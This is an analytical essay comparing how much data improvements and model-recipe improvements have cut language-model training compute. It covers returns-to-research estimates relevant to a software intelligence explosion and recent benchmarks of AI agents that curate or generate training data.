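| Change | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers inside the model before each layer's main computations instead of after | 1.87× |
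| AdamW, the usual optimizer, instead of the simpler SGD | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a newer formula inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× |

At this small scale, all the changes they tested, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gave a combined saving of 7.9×. Adding rough estimates from other papers for better datasets, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their parameters for each token) raises the saving to about 76×, which is still almost 300 times too small.

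They attribute the rest to efficiency gains that depend on scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and found that loss above its floor fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for Transformers, where C is training compute, so the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level they use for 2023, gives an early Transformer a compute-efficiency multiplier of 352× over an LSTM.

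Another 3.7× comes from a change in how developers divided compute between parameters and tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended large models trained on relatively little text, and Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this with Chinchilla. The remaining changes contribute 2.6×, mostly from mixture-of-experts models. Together, the gains multiply to about 3,360×, and the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 percent of that on a logarithmic scale.

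The total is very uncertain because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent, holding the results measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×.

Gundlach and colleagues' total of 3,360× leaves out data, which they estimate at up to 3×. The total falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5, and they suggest that data selection, tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the exponents could explain the gap.

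Scale dependence also means that efficiency can improve without any new idea. A developer who adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only bought more chips would become more efficient every year relative to an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage of mixture-of-experts Transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year as training runs get larger, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about 2×.

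### Why the two studies give different answers

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same corpus, C4, and measured loss on held-out C4 text, so their experiments could not detect any gain from better data. Ho and colleagues based their 22,000× figure on prediction error too, and better training data may do little to improve predictions of a fixed text. For example, a corpus with more scientific explanations can help a model answer science questions without helping it predict ordinary web pages. The missing factor of 6.5 therefore does not measure how much data has contributed to benchmark performance.

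Patel and Han used benchmarks, which tend to favour data work. Developers choose filters partly by how well the resulting models answer test questions, many of which resemble those in OLMES. A new optimizer usually lowers loss on all kinds of text, but only part of that improvement shows up in multiple-choice scores.

The periods differ too. Patel and Han start in 2019, when GPT-2 already used the Transformer, so their comparison excludes the largest gain in model design. They also found the best split between parameters and tokens for every recipe, which removes any gain from the Chinchilla correction. This hardly matters at their scale, since the formula Gundlach and colleagues derived gives a saving of almost exactly 1× at 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the same approach would miss the correction's 3.7× saving.

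### The case that most progress was data

Before Patel and Han ran their experiment, the AI researcher Beren Millidge had argued that data is important. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's much older Llama 2, but perform far better. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to benchmark tasks. AI companies also pay heavily for data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply questions and answers written by people, each had revenue of around a billion dollars a year.

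This evidence is indirect. Qwen3's corpus is bigger as well as better, so the comparison mixes the effect of better data with that of extra training compute. High spending shows that companies expect better data to help, but not how much compute it saves. Millidge acknowledged that the case rested mainly on experience and proposed training models with old and new recipes on both old and new data, which is roughly what Patel and Han did.

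Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, partly agrees and finds the argument strongest for synthetic data and distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with about 3 percent of the training compute, a saving of more than 30× before counting the compute used to train the teacher. Ho remains unsure because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

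Ho also has doubts about scale dependence. Gundlach and colleagues tested LSTMs only up to about 10¹⁷ FLOP, then extended the two curves to much larger budgets, where the curves might behave differently. Scale dependence also cannot easily explain why models kept improving in a year when training compute grew little. Ho thinks better data explains that more naturally, and concludes that both scale dependence and better data matter.

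### Dividing up a 600-fold fall in cost

Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. By January 2026, nanochat, a public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, could train a comparable model for about $73. Both models score about 0.26 on the DataComp-LM core benchmarks, where 1 is perfect. nanochat's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* attributes the roughly 600-fold reduction to better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

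Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggested a division:

| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better architecture, optimizer and other parts of the recipe | 5× |
| Software that uses the chips better | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |
| Product | 600× |

Only the hardware figure is based on a separate estimate, that computation per dollar grows by 30 percent a year. Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, chose the other factors so that the product came to 600. The 8× for data reflects the switch from GPT-2's collection of pages linked from Reddit to FineWeb-Edu. This figure is plausible because Patel and Han found 12.0× for the move from an imitation of GPT-2's corpus to Ultra-FineWeb, which is newer than FineWeb-Edu. Their 3.7× for recipes is also fairly close to the 5× in the table.

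Some commenters objected that Byrnes underestimated how much compute model design had saved. One listed techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including new ways to divide work among the parts of a mixture-of-experts model. One of those researchers replied that their study stops in 2023 and that many of these techniques came later. Byrnes first estimated that model design had saved 3–5× since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, but raised this to about 10× after the discussion.

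Another objection was that better software seems to have added little. Large training runs used about 30 percent of their chips' theoretical speed in 2019, and Llama 3.1's training used 38 to 43 percent in 2024. The commenter suggested that most work on software only makes up for the extra communication between chips as clusters grow, and Byrnes adopted this point in the revised version.

The commenters also disagreed about what counts as data. One argued that synthetic text belongs with algorithms because better algorithms produce it, and that problems written for reinforcement learning would be useless without the training method. Another pointed out that a program had filtered FineWeb-Edu. A corpus swap avoids part of this dispute because it keeps the training recipe the same, however the text was produced. But it doesn't show how to divide the credit when a new kind of data works only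 with a new training method.

### What changing only the dataset did for nanochat

The nanochat project publicly lists the fastest runs to reach GPT-2's score on eight H100 chips. In March 2026 the record fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a factor of 1.37, and nanochat describes the change as a switch to ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy had tried to replace FineWeb-Edu several times, including with DCLM and data from OLMo's developers, and the results got worse each time.

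When the dataset changed, the model also shrank from 26 layers to 24, and the number of training tokens per parameter rose from 8.25 to 9.5. An earlier 24-layer model trained on FineWeb-Edu had needed 12 tokens per parameter, so at equal depth the saving was about 1.26×. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dataset, because the newer run used less precise arithmetic. The score varied from 0.251 to 0.268 across seven identical runs on ClimbMix, and three of them fell below GPT-2's 0.2565.

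ClimbMix may also suit these benchmarks unusually well. Nvidia chose its mixture by testing on practice questions from PIQA, ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, and the core score includes ARC. Nvidia's *CLIMB* reports that the gains carried over to the other benchmarks it tested.

Other changes saved less time. Less precise arithmetic and larger batches had together cut the time from 3.04 to 2.76 hours, a factor of 1.10. Six days after the dataset change, nanochat's training time fell further to 1.80 hours, a factor of 1.12, through changes that an AI system had found by running its own experiments on a 12-layer model. That run scored well above GPT-2, so it could probably have been a little shorter.

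The NanoGPT speedrun, a related contest, shows how much people can speed up training without changing the data. Participants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records from 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. But this factor measures time rather than compute, and part of it comes from using the chips more efficiently. Contributors also tailored their changes to one small model and one target, so the changes might save much less in a large run.

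### Controlled gains from architectures and optimizers

The best recent evidence on architecture at larger scale comes from Allen-Zhu, who tested a small addition called Canon layers. In a Transformer, information passes between tokens only through attention, a general mechanism that can reach any earlier token. A Canon layer adds a direct connection to the three preceding tokens:

h′ₜ = w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃,

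where hₜ is the list of numbers that represents token t inside the model and the weights w are learned. The layers add less than 0.2 percent to the parameters and about 2 to 3 percent to the time per training step.

Allen-Zhu trained models with and without Canon layers on a trillion tokens from the best part of Nemotron-CC, using the two best learning rates for each. Models with Canon layers matched the ordinary model's final MMLU score with 25 percent fewer tokens at 1.3 billion parameters, 32 percent fewer at 3 billion and 28 percent fewer at 8 billion. The 28 percent saving is a compute multiplier of 1 / 0.72 ≈ 1.4×. The 8-billion-parameter model was overtrained, so a developer who could choose a larger one would probably save less, the equivalent of about 1.3× by the refitted loss formula.

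At 8 billion parameters, adding Canon layers, an architecture change, raised MMLU from 60.6 to 62.4. When Nvidia replaced DCLM-Baseline with the best part of Nemotron-CC at the same model size and number of tokens, MMLU rose from 53.4 to 59.0. The data change added about three times as many points as the architecture change, though the baselines differ and the rewritten text in Nemotron-CC took extra compute to produce.

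Earlier tests with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens had mostly failed to show the benefit of Canon layers, because the benefit was smaller than the variation between runs. Allen-Zhu could not tell whether longer training or the better corpus later made it visible. Even the earlier tests used almost 80 times as much compute as the largest run in Patel and Han's experiment, so that experiment may have missed some gains from model design.

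Newer optimizers have saved less compute in careful tests than first claimed. AdamW has been the standard for years, and two newer optimizers, Muon and SOAP, account for how the parameters in each layer relate to one another. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2025) found that one widely repeated 2× saving for Muon came from a comparison in which AdamW had a notably low learning rate. The table compares the controlled results with two changes of dataset.

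| Change | Scale of the test | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Muon instead of AdamW | Original NanoGPT speedrun | 1.3× |
| SOAP instead of AdamW | 300–520 million parameters | 1.2–1.3× |
| Muon and similar optimizers instead of AdamW | 1.2 billion parameters | at most 1.1× |
| Canon layers | 8 billion parameters | 1.3–1.4× |
| ClimbMix instead of FineWeb-Edu | nanochat | 1.3–1.4× |
| Best part of Nemotron-CC instead of DCLM-Baseline | 8 billion parameters | 2.0–3.3× |

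New optimizers may still matter in large runs. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW in models with several billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens. They also continued to work well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse at that size. Larger batches let a developer spread a run over more chips and finish sooner. A compute multiplier does not measure this benefit.

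### Data hidden in developer differences

Statistical studies of finished models cover much larger training runs but cannot separate the effects of data from those of design. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They fitted a formula that predicts each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from its training compute, release period and developer. They treated any difference between the actual and predicted scores as specific to the model.

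Between early 2023 and late 2024, progress shared by all developers had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. Differences between developers were larger. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 61 times as efficiently. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

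Better data could contribute to all three figures. New public corpora help every developer, private datasets help one developer, and text aimed at a particular test helps one model. Mertens and colleagues list high-quality datasets and teacher models among the possible reasons for differences between developers. Microsoft's lead fits this explanation, since its Phi models learned partly from synthetic textbooks, and the researchers counted the compute used to train each model but not to generate its text. On difficult maths problems, the spread between models from the same developer rises to 186×, which might reflect training data aimed at mathematics. But the researchers did not measure data quality, so they could not test these explanations.

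Training compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 between the best model of the first period and the best of the last, which gives a scale for judging the savings from both better data and better model design. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the performance of leading models to compute.

### Making larger runs possible

Patel and Han think model research contributed mainly by making much larger training runs possible, and they warn against concluding from their figures that it mattered little. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, chips can run out of memory, and communication between chips can become too slow. Better placement of the rescaling steps keeps training stable, and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, reduces the time spent moving data within a chip. Such changes may save almost no FLOP in a small run that already works.

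A compute multiplier cannot measure this benefit. It is the ratio of the compute two recipes need to reach the same result, so it is undefined if the older recipe never reaches that result. Gundlach and colleagues ran into a mild version of this problem when they struggled to train a Transformer with SGD at batch sizes above 128. An old recipe that needs 3.7× as much compute as a newer one at 10¹⁹ FLOP might fail completely at 10²⁵ FLOP.

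The same argument applies to data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 5.8 trillion tokens. OpenWebText has 9 billion, so the model would have to go through it more than 600 times. By the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, repeating that corpus can never make it equivalent to more than about 148 billion fresh tokens. Developers needed both larger corpora and more robust recipes to use the extra compute, and Patel and Han's small runs don't measure either contribution.

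## Does data research yield more or less per unit of effort than model research?

The evidence does not show whether data research or model research yields more per unit of effort. In Patel and Han's experiment, better corpora saved more pretraining compute between 2019 and 2025 than better recipes did, but researchers may also have put much more work into the corpora, and a fair comparison has to account for the effort behind each gain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists the published estimates of the returns to AI software research, and none of them is for data alone.

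### Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort

Economists describe the returns to research with a number called r. It is the number of times that efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency here means how little training compute a model needs to reach a fixed result, and cumulative effort is all the research done so far, counted for example in researcher-years. If both grow at steady rates,

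r = ln(yearly growth of efficiency) / ln(yearly growth of cumulative effort).

Suppose that efficiency triples every year while cumulative effort doubles. Then r = ln 3 / ln 2 ≈ 1.6.

The formula comes from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* writes it as

(1/A) × dA/dt = θA^(−β)E^λ,

where A is efficiency, E is the current research effort and θ is a constant. The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. A larger β means that progress gets harder more quickly as the easy ideas run out. λ is below 1 if people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, which gives r = λ/β.

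Yearly effort and cumulative effort grow at the same rate in a field that has grown steadily for a long time, but not in a young field. If a team of ten works on web filters for seven years without hiring anyone, its yearly effort stays constant, but its cumulative effort rises from 10 person-years after the first year to 70 after the seventh, an average of about 1.4× a year.

### Why 1 is the threshold

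Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When their software becomes twice as efficient, they do research twice as fast. Each further doubling of efficiency requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before.

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives an example on each side of that value. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, so progress slows. If r is 3, each doubling takes only 63 percent as long as the last. When the first takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and progress keeps accelerating until r falls, perhaps because the software approaches a physical limit.

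One reason this threshold does not apply directly to data research is that the number of AI researchers a stock of chips can support depends on the compute needed to run a model, while better data mainly saves training compute. Eth and Davidson expect the two kinds of efficiency to improve at similar rates. They cite OpenAI's finding that the efficiency of image-recognition programs doubled about every 15 months for running them and every 16 months for training them.

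Second, data research does not need an r above 1 by itself. If the savings from data and recipes multiply, and researchers double their effort on both, their r values add. Two fields with an r of 0.6 each would have a combined r of 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1.

### Estimates for AI software as a whole

The table gives the main published estimates. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures effort in two ways, by counting papers and by combining OpenAI's staff and compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also combines staff and compute. Eth and Davidson's range is a best guess, and the other ranges are 90 or 95 percent intervals.

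| Field | Central r | Range | Measure of effort | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tests of proposed changes | Epoch AI |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Authors of papers | Eth and Davidson, from Epoch's analysis |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Papers | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Papers | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | about 0.96 | – | OpenAI's staff and compute | Calculated from Ho and Whitfill's figures |
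| AI software | about 1 | – | Staff and compute | Cunningham and colleagues |
| AI software | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Staff | Tadepalli |
| AI software | – | 1–4 | Several | Eth and Davidson |

For comparison, Epoch AI cites an r of about 0.3 for the whole US economy, so software research seems to have unusually high returns. But most of the ranges include the threshold of 1, so researchers cannot tell whether AI software is above or below it.

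The chess estimate has the best data behind it. Developers of Stockfish, an open chess program, measure how much each accepted change improves its play and record how many tests they run, so Epoch AI could track both progress and effort over time. In most other fields, researchers have only one average growth rate for efficiency, and it is often very uncertain. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that better algorithms in computer vision were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months. If growth in effort stayed the same, an r of 1.4 at a nine-month doubling time would become 3.2 at four months and 0.5 at 25 months.

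Effort is just as hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill point out that papers on language models leave out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that the Transformer took from computer vision. Their other method uses growth at OpenAI since late 2022, where compute spending grew about 3.7× a year and staff about 2.3×. With about two thirds of the weight on compute, combined effort grew about 3.2× a year while efficiency grew about 3×, which gives the r of 0.96 in the table. This method leaves out academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so the true r may be higher.

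Ho and Whitfill also estimate that r would effectively fall by a factor of three if AI researchers multiplied while the compute for their experiments stayed fixed. That would put all their estimates of r below 1.

The speed of progress is also disputed. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, now thinks that software efficiency grows about 10× a year, including gains after pretraining, instead of the 3× that most estimates assume. With the same growth in effort, that would roughly double r, because ln 10 is about 2.1 times ln 3. But Ho also suspects that much of the gain came from using a few scale-dependent ideas in ever larger training runs, in which case the estimates overstate the contribution of research effort. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether software progress could sustain its own acceleration,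 while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 percent.

The vision estimates come closest to an r for model research, because Erdil and Besiroglu counted larger datasets separately from better algorithms. There is no equivalent estimate for data research. Epoch AI's estimated r of about 1.6 for "data efficiency" in reinforcement learning is also for model research, because the term refers to algorithms that learn from less experience. Cunningham and colleagues leave a separate treatment of data research to future work.

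### The same gains with different amounts of effort

A large gain does not show that r is high, because r also depends on how fast research effort grew. Eth and Davidson cite a study of many kinds of computer algorithms that found a median improvement of only 28 percent a year on large problems. They still put r at around 4 for these algorithms, because the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by only about 7 percent a year. Language models have improved much faster despite a lower r, because the effort behind them has also grown much faster.

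The same calculation works with Patel and Han's growth rates of 1.51× a year for data and 1.24× for model recipes. Their natural logarithms are 0.412 and 0.215. Nobody knows how fast the effort on either one grew, so the table's effort rates are assumptions.

| Assumed yearly growth of data effort | Assumed yearly growth of model effort | r for data | r for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 1.5× | 1.02 | 0.53 |
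| 2.2× | 1.5× | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 2.5× | 1.5× | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 2.5× | 2.5× | 0.45 | 0.23 |

If both efforts grew 1.5× a year, data research had about twice the returns of model research. If data effort grew 2.5× and model effort 1.5×, data research had slightly lower returns, even though it saved more compute. Data research has the higher returns (r) only if the logarithm of its effort grew less than 1.9 times as fast as that of model effort (0.412 / 0.215 ≈ 1.9). With model effort growing 1.5× a year, this means data effort growing less than about 2.2× a year.

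The factor of 1.9 is uncertain. Moving both of Patel and Han's rates by one standard deviation in opposite directions gives a range of 1.5 to 2.6. The savings also overlap, and dividing the overlap with the Shapley method from the previous section raises the factor to about 2.5, which makes it easier for data research to yield more per unit of effort than model research.

For data to have the lower r, data effort must have grown much faster than model effort. If model effort grew 1.5× a year for six years, or about 11-fold in total, data effort would have had to grow more than 106-fold, raising the ratio of data research to model research more than ninefold. That is possible if very few people worked on data in 2019. If model effort instead grew 2.3× a year, as OpenAI's staff did later, the ratio would have had to rise almost a hundredfold, which is much less plausible. This is weak evidence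 that data has the higher r in public pretraining research, although OpenAI's hiring may be a poor guide to how fast effort grew among the researchers who built public recipes and corpora.

These values are not directly comparable with the estimates for AI software as a whole. Patel and Han found a gain of only 1.57× a year from changing both the corpus and the recipe. On a logarithmic scale, that is about half the usual estimate of 3× a year, because their small runs leave out several kinds of progress.

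### What is known about effort

Researchers have several rough measures of effort, but none that separates data work from model work over time.

| Measure | What is known | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Ho and Whitfill counted papers on language processing and deep learning | Unpublished work at companies, and any split between data and models |
| Staff | Grew about 2–3× a year at leading developers in 2023–2025 | Which employees do research, and on what |
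| Compute for experiments | About 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 | Whether an experiment tested a corpus or a recipe |
| AI systems doing research | The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | The starting share, and what the code was for |
| Payments for data | Surge AI's revenue had passed $1 billion by August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data | Work done in-house, and whether the money pays for research |

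The staff and compute figures come from Cunningham and colleagues' review, and the payment figures come from Ho's article for Epoch AI. DatologyAI counted 69 people on the data teams for GPT-4. Such counts are rare for leading companies, but one count is not enough to calculate a growth rate. Headcount may also soon be a poor measure of effort in both data and model research, given the 100-fold rise in AI coding.

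Compute for experiments is hard to divide between data research and model research, even with full access to a company's records. Teams train small models to test both new data mixtures and new optimizers, and one run can test both.

Payments for data are the most visible figure and probably the most misleading. If a developer pays chemists to write a thousand worked answers, the next thousand will cost about as much. If it instead finds a better way to choose or rewrite text, it can use that method on any number of documents. Only this second kind of work counts as research effort for r. Much of the money also goes to fine-tuning examples and to training environments, which are simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. Patel and Han measured neither, so dividing their gain by this spending would mix up two stages of training.

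Companies' spending is some evidence of what they expect. Cunningham and colleagues show that a company that minimizes its costs will divide its budget among inputs in proportion to how strongly the result responds to each one. If a developer spends twice as much on data as on researchers, it presumably believes that 1 percent more data helps about twice as much as 1 percent more research staff. Patel and Han propose estimating the value of data this way, by comparing what AI companies pay data suppliers with what they spend on compute and researchers. But Cunningham and colleagues found "minimal existing estimates" of data spending by AI companies. The comparison also wouldn't estimate r, because it would measure the value of more data rather than the returns to finding better methods.

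### Reasons to expect flatter returns from data

Public data research has worked mostly on one collection of web pages. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. A shortage of text would not by itself lower the returns to research, and could raise them, because a method that gets more out of the same text is more valuable when text is the main constraint.

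A more direct problem is that selection can only improve data so much. If one token in ten in a crawl is useful and the rest teach the model nothing, a perfect filter would make the average token ten times as valuable, and further research on filters could not improve on that. If the current filter already produces text that is half useful, a better one can at most double its value. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about low-level chip software, where a program that runs at 50 percent of the chip's top speed can become at most twice as fast.

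The results for web filters fit this account. DCLM-Baseline saved about 5.7× over RefinedWeb, while FLUX, two years later, saved about 1.5× over DCLM-Baseline, or about 1.22× a year. If effort on filters grew 1.5× a year over those two years, r was about 0.5, half the value for data in the first row of the earlier table. r would have stayed at 1 only if cumulative effort grew by just 22 percent a year, which seems unlikely in such an active field. But FLUX may not be the best filter anyone could have built by 2026. The filters behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline also agreed on only a tenth of the pages that either one selected, so it is not at all clear that filters are close to perfect.

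Early gains can also be large because they come from fixing easy mistakes. Once developers extract the text of web pages properly, they cannot make that gain again. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up. One is the removal of duplicated text, and the other is the Chinchilla correction, which belongs to model research, so model research has used up large, easy gains too. Recent gains measured in controlled comparisons are also of similar size, at 1.35× to 1.5× for web filters and 1.1× to 1.4× for changes to the model recipe. Easy early gains therefore give little reason to expect a lower r for data than for models.

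Cunningham and colleagues instead distinguish between two kinds of data research. They describe filtering pretraining text as apparently a one-time boost, but think developers could keep expanding the supply of data for later training. Results for synthetic pretraining text also suggest that progress has slowed in filtering rather than in data research as a whole. The best part of Nemotron-CC, almost half of it synthetic, saved 2.0× to 3.3× in training compute over DCLM-Baseline within a year, and DatologyAI reported a further 2.7× over a mixture that included Nvidia's synthetic text. These figures exclude the compute used to generate the text.

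### Reasons to expect steeper returns from data

Developers can combine sources, filters, formats and orderings in an enormous number of ways, and they can test many of them with little compute. *DataDecide* trained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, starting at 4 million parameters. Small runs like these often identify the better corpus, as experiments with DataComp-LM also showed.

But many of the untested choices may not help. Penedo and colleagues, for example, kept only three of their 16 candidate rules for FineWeb. Repeated testing also has diminishing returns when every test starts from the same corpus. Suppose the logarithms of the savings factors from random changes to a corpus follow a bell curve centred on zero. If the best of 10 changes typically saves 1.2×, the best of 1,000 saves only about 1.5×. Researchers do better when they can build each improvement on the last, or when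 a new idea gives them a different set of changes to try.

New generators are one source of such ideas. Switching to DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces nearly doubled the s1 model's score on AIME 2025 with very little additional data research. But most of the work behind that gain went into building DeepSeek-R1, so crediting the gain to data research without counting that work makes the estimate of r for data too high. Larger generators also do not always produce better training text, as the rephrasing experiments showed.

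Data research may also have had fewer people working on it, which would not raise r but would mean that each doubling of cumulative effort takes fewer researcher-years. Suppose researchers have spent 1,000 researcher-years on data and 4,000 on models, and r is 0.5 for both. Another 1,000 researcher-years would double the cumulative effort on data, for an efficiency gain of 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41×. The same work on models would increase cumulative effort by only a quarter, for a gain of 1.25^0.5 ≈ 1.12×. Even if r for data were only 0.3, the gain from data research would be 2^0.3 ≈ 1.23×. Data research could therefore yield more per additional researcher despite a lower r, until the field grew large enough to lose this advantage.

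Data research may only look like the smaller field, because the leading companies keep their data work secret. If public researchers were partly catching up with private methods in 2024, any public count leaves out much of the effort behind that year's gains, and an r based on public work would be too high.

### How researchers could measure r for data

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by counting experiments instead of people, as the chess estimate suggests. Two public projects already keep one side of the comparison fixed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants improve the model recipe while the dataset stays the same, and *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* points out that every record comes with its architecture, training curves and time. DataComp-LM fixes the recipe and lets participants change the corpus. If participants in both also logged their failed attempts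 and the compute they used, researchers could estimate r for each side in the same units. Both projects would have to aim at the same benchmarks, because the speedrun currently measures loss on FineWeb, which is not a fair way to compare corpora. The results would still apply only to small models and would leave out the private research that leading companies rely on.

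## Could AI researchers keep improving the data?

In much past work on training text, a team changed the corpus, trained a small model on it, and kept the change if the model's scores rose. This kind of test, which varies one part of a system to measure its effect, is called an ablation. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who says that many past improvements in pretraining text look like changes that automated researchers could find by running ablations. Data progress might therefore speed up a lot once AI systems do the research. Experiments from 2026 suggest that AI agents can already carry out this process and match published methods on small tasks, but they do not yet show that the gains persist in large training runs or build on one another.

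In an article for Epoch AI, Ho gives another reason why data might be easier to automate than model design. The savings from scale-dependent changes such as the Transformer would stop growing if AI researchers had to work with a fixed stock of chips. The savings from better data may depend less on larger training runs. Ho suggests that AI systems might sustain rapid progress just by building better environments for reinforcement learning, which would help keep r above its threshold of 1.

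Ho does not know how far improvements in data could go, and says they may also depend on scale. Ho also asks why researchers haven't already found large gains at fixed compute if such gains are easy to find.

### Agents that choose data

An AI agent is a language model that can write and run programs on its own. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents design filters for ClimbMix, the Nvidia dataset that nanochat uses. Each filter picked about 2.6 percent of the documents, using features such as length, topic and how well a small model predicts the text. Each search ran for 200 steps, in which the agent revised the filter based on how well a 125-million-parameter model did after training on a sample of the selected documents.

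*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten tries at choosing 10,000 of 665,000 examples for fine-tuning a model that answers questions about images. In a second task, an agent filtered captioned images for pretraining. The table gives the best result from each approach. Results for web text are losses in bits per byte, so lower is better.

| Task | Random choice | Best human-designed method | Agent |
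|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, 125 million parameters (loss) | 0.9484 | 0.9550 | 0.9475 |
| Web text, 897 million parameters (loss) | 0.7346 | 0.7401 | 0.7334 |
| Web text, 1.3 billion parameters (loss) | 0.7055 | 0.7124 | 0.7064 |
| Image questions (average score) | 31.9 | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Captioned images (average score) | 12.5 | 14.7 | 16.6 |

On web text, the agents beat the human-designed filters mainly because those filters did worse than random choice. The text came from ClimbMix, which Nvidia had already filtered, and methods that work on raw pages can harm a clean corpus. Compared with random choice, the agents lowered loss by less than 0.2 percent, and the gain disappeared at 1.3 billion parameters. This test somewhat favours random choice, because the held-out text also came from ClimbMix. On the core benchmarks, the better agent-made filter scored 27.3 at the largest size, compared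 with 26.1 for random choice. That difference would correspond to a compute saving of about 1.3× by the rough conversion from DataComp-LM, but it is not statistically significant.

The agents did better with images, although they explored little. In one run of ten tries, only two tries introduced a new kind of method, and most of the others adjusted the share of each source. When the researchers required the agent to adapt a published method on every try, its average rose only slightly, to 34.0, but its best run reached 34.9, which beat the published methods even when those methods used ten times as many examples.

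In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026) had agents choose maths examples for fine-tuning, then tested the results on benchmarks not used in the search. Compared with a random subset, the agents' selection raised the share of problems that the model solved at least once in several attempts by 5.85 points. Average accuracy per attempt rose by only 1.7 points. The researchers did not compare the agents' selection with a method designed by people.

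### Agents that write data

Rewriting data has brought larger recent gains than filtering it, so agents' ability to produce new training material matters more than their ability to filter. In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave each of four agents 16 hours and $500 of training to improve a 35-billion-parameter model on one benchmark at a time. The best agent raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, from 12 to 46 percent. On science questions, two of the four agents made the model worse.

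The agents also used feedback unreliably. A later dataset beat the first one in 14 of 24 runs. But of the 23 runs that continued after reaching their best score, 18 ended with a worse dataset and five only matched their best.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with professional developers. The agents had ten hours on one H100 chip and chose both the data and the training method. The best agent's models averaged 23.2 percent on seven benchmarks, while the developers' own fine-tuned versions averaged 51.1. The original models averaged 18.1 when shown a few worked examples. The developers used far more compute, so the gap does not measure skill alone. The gap is also shrinking. An agent from September 2025 scored 9.9, one from November scored 17.1, and a later version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9 for the best agent.

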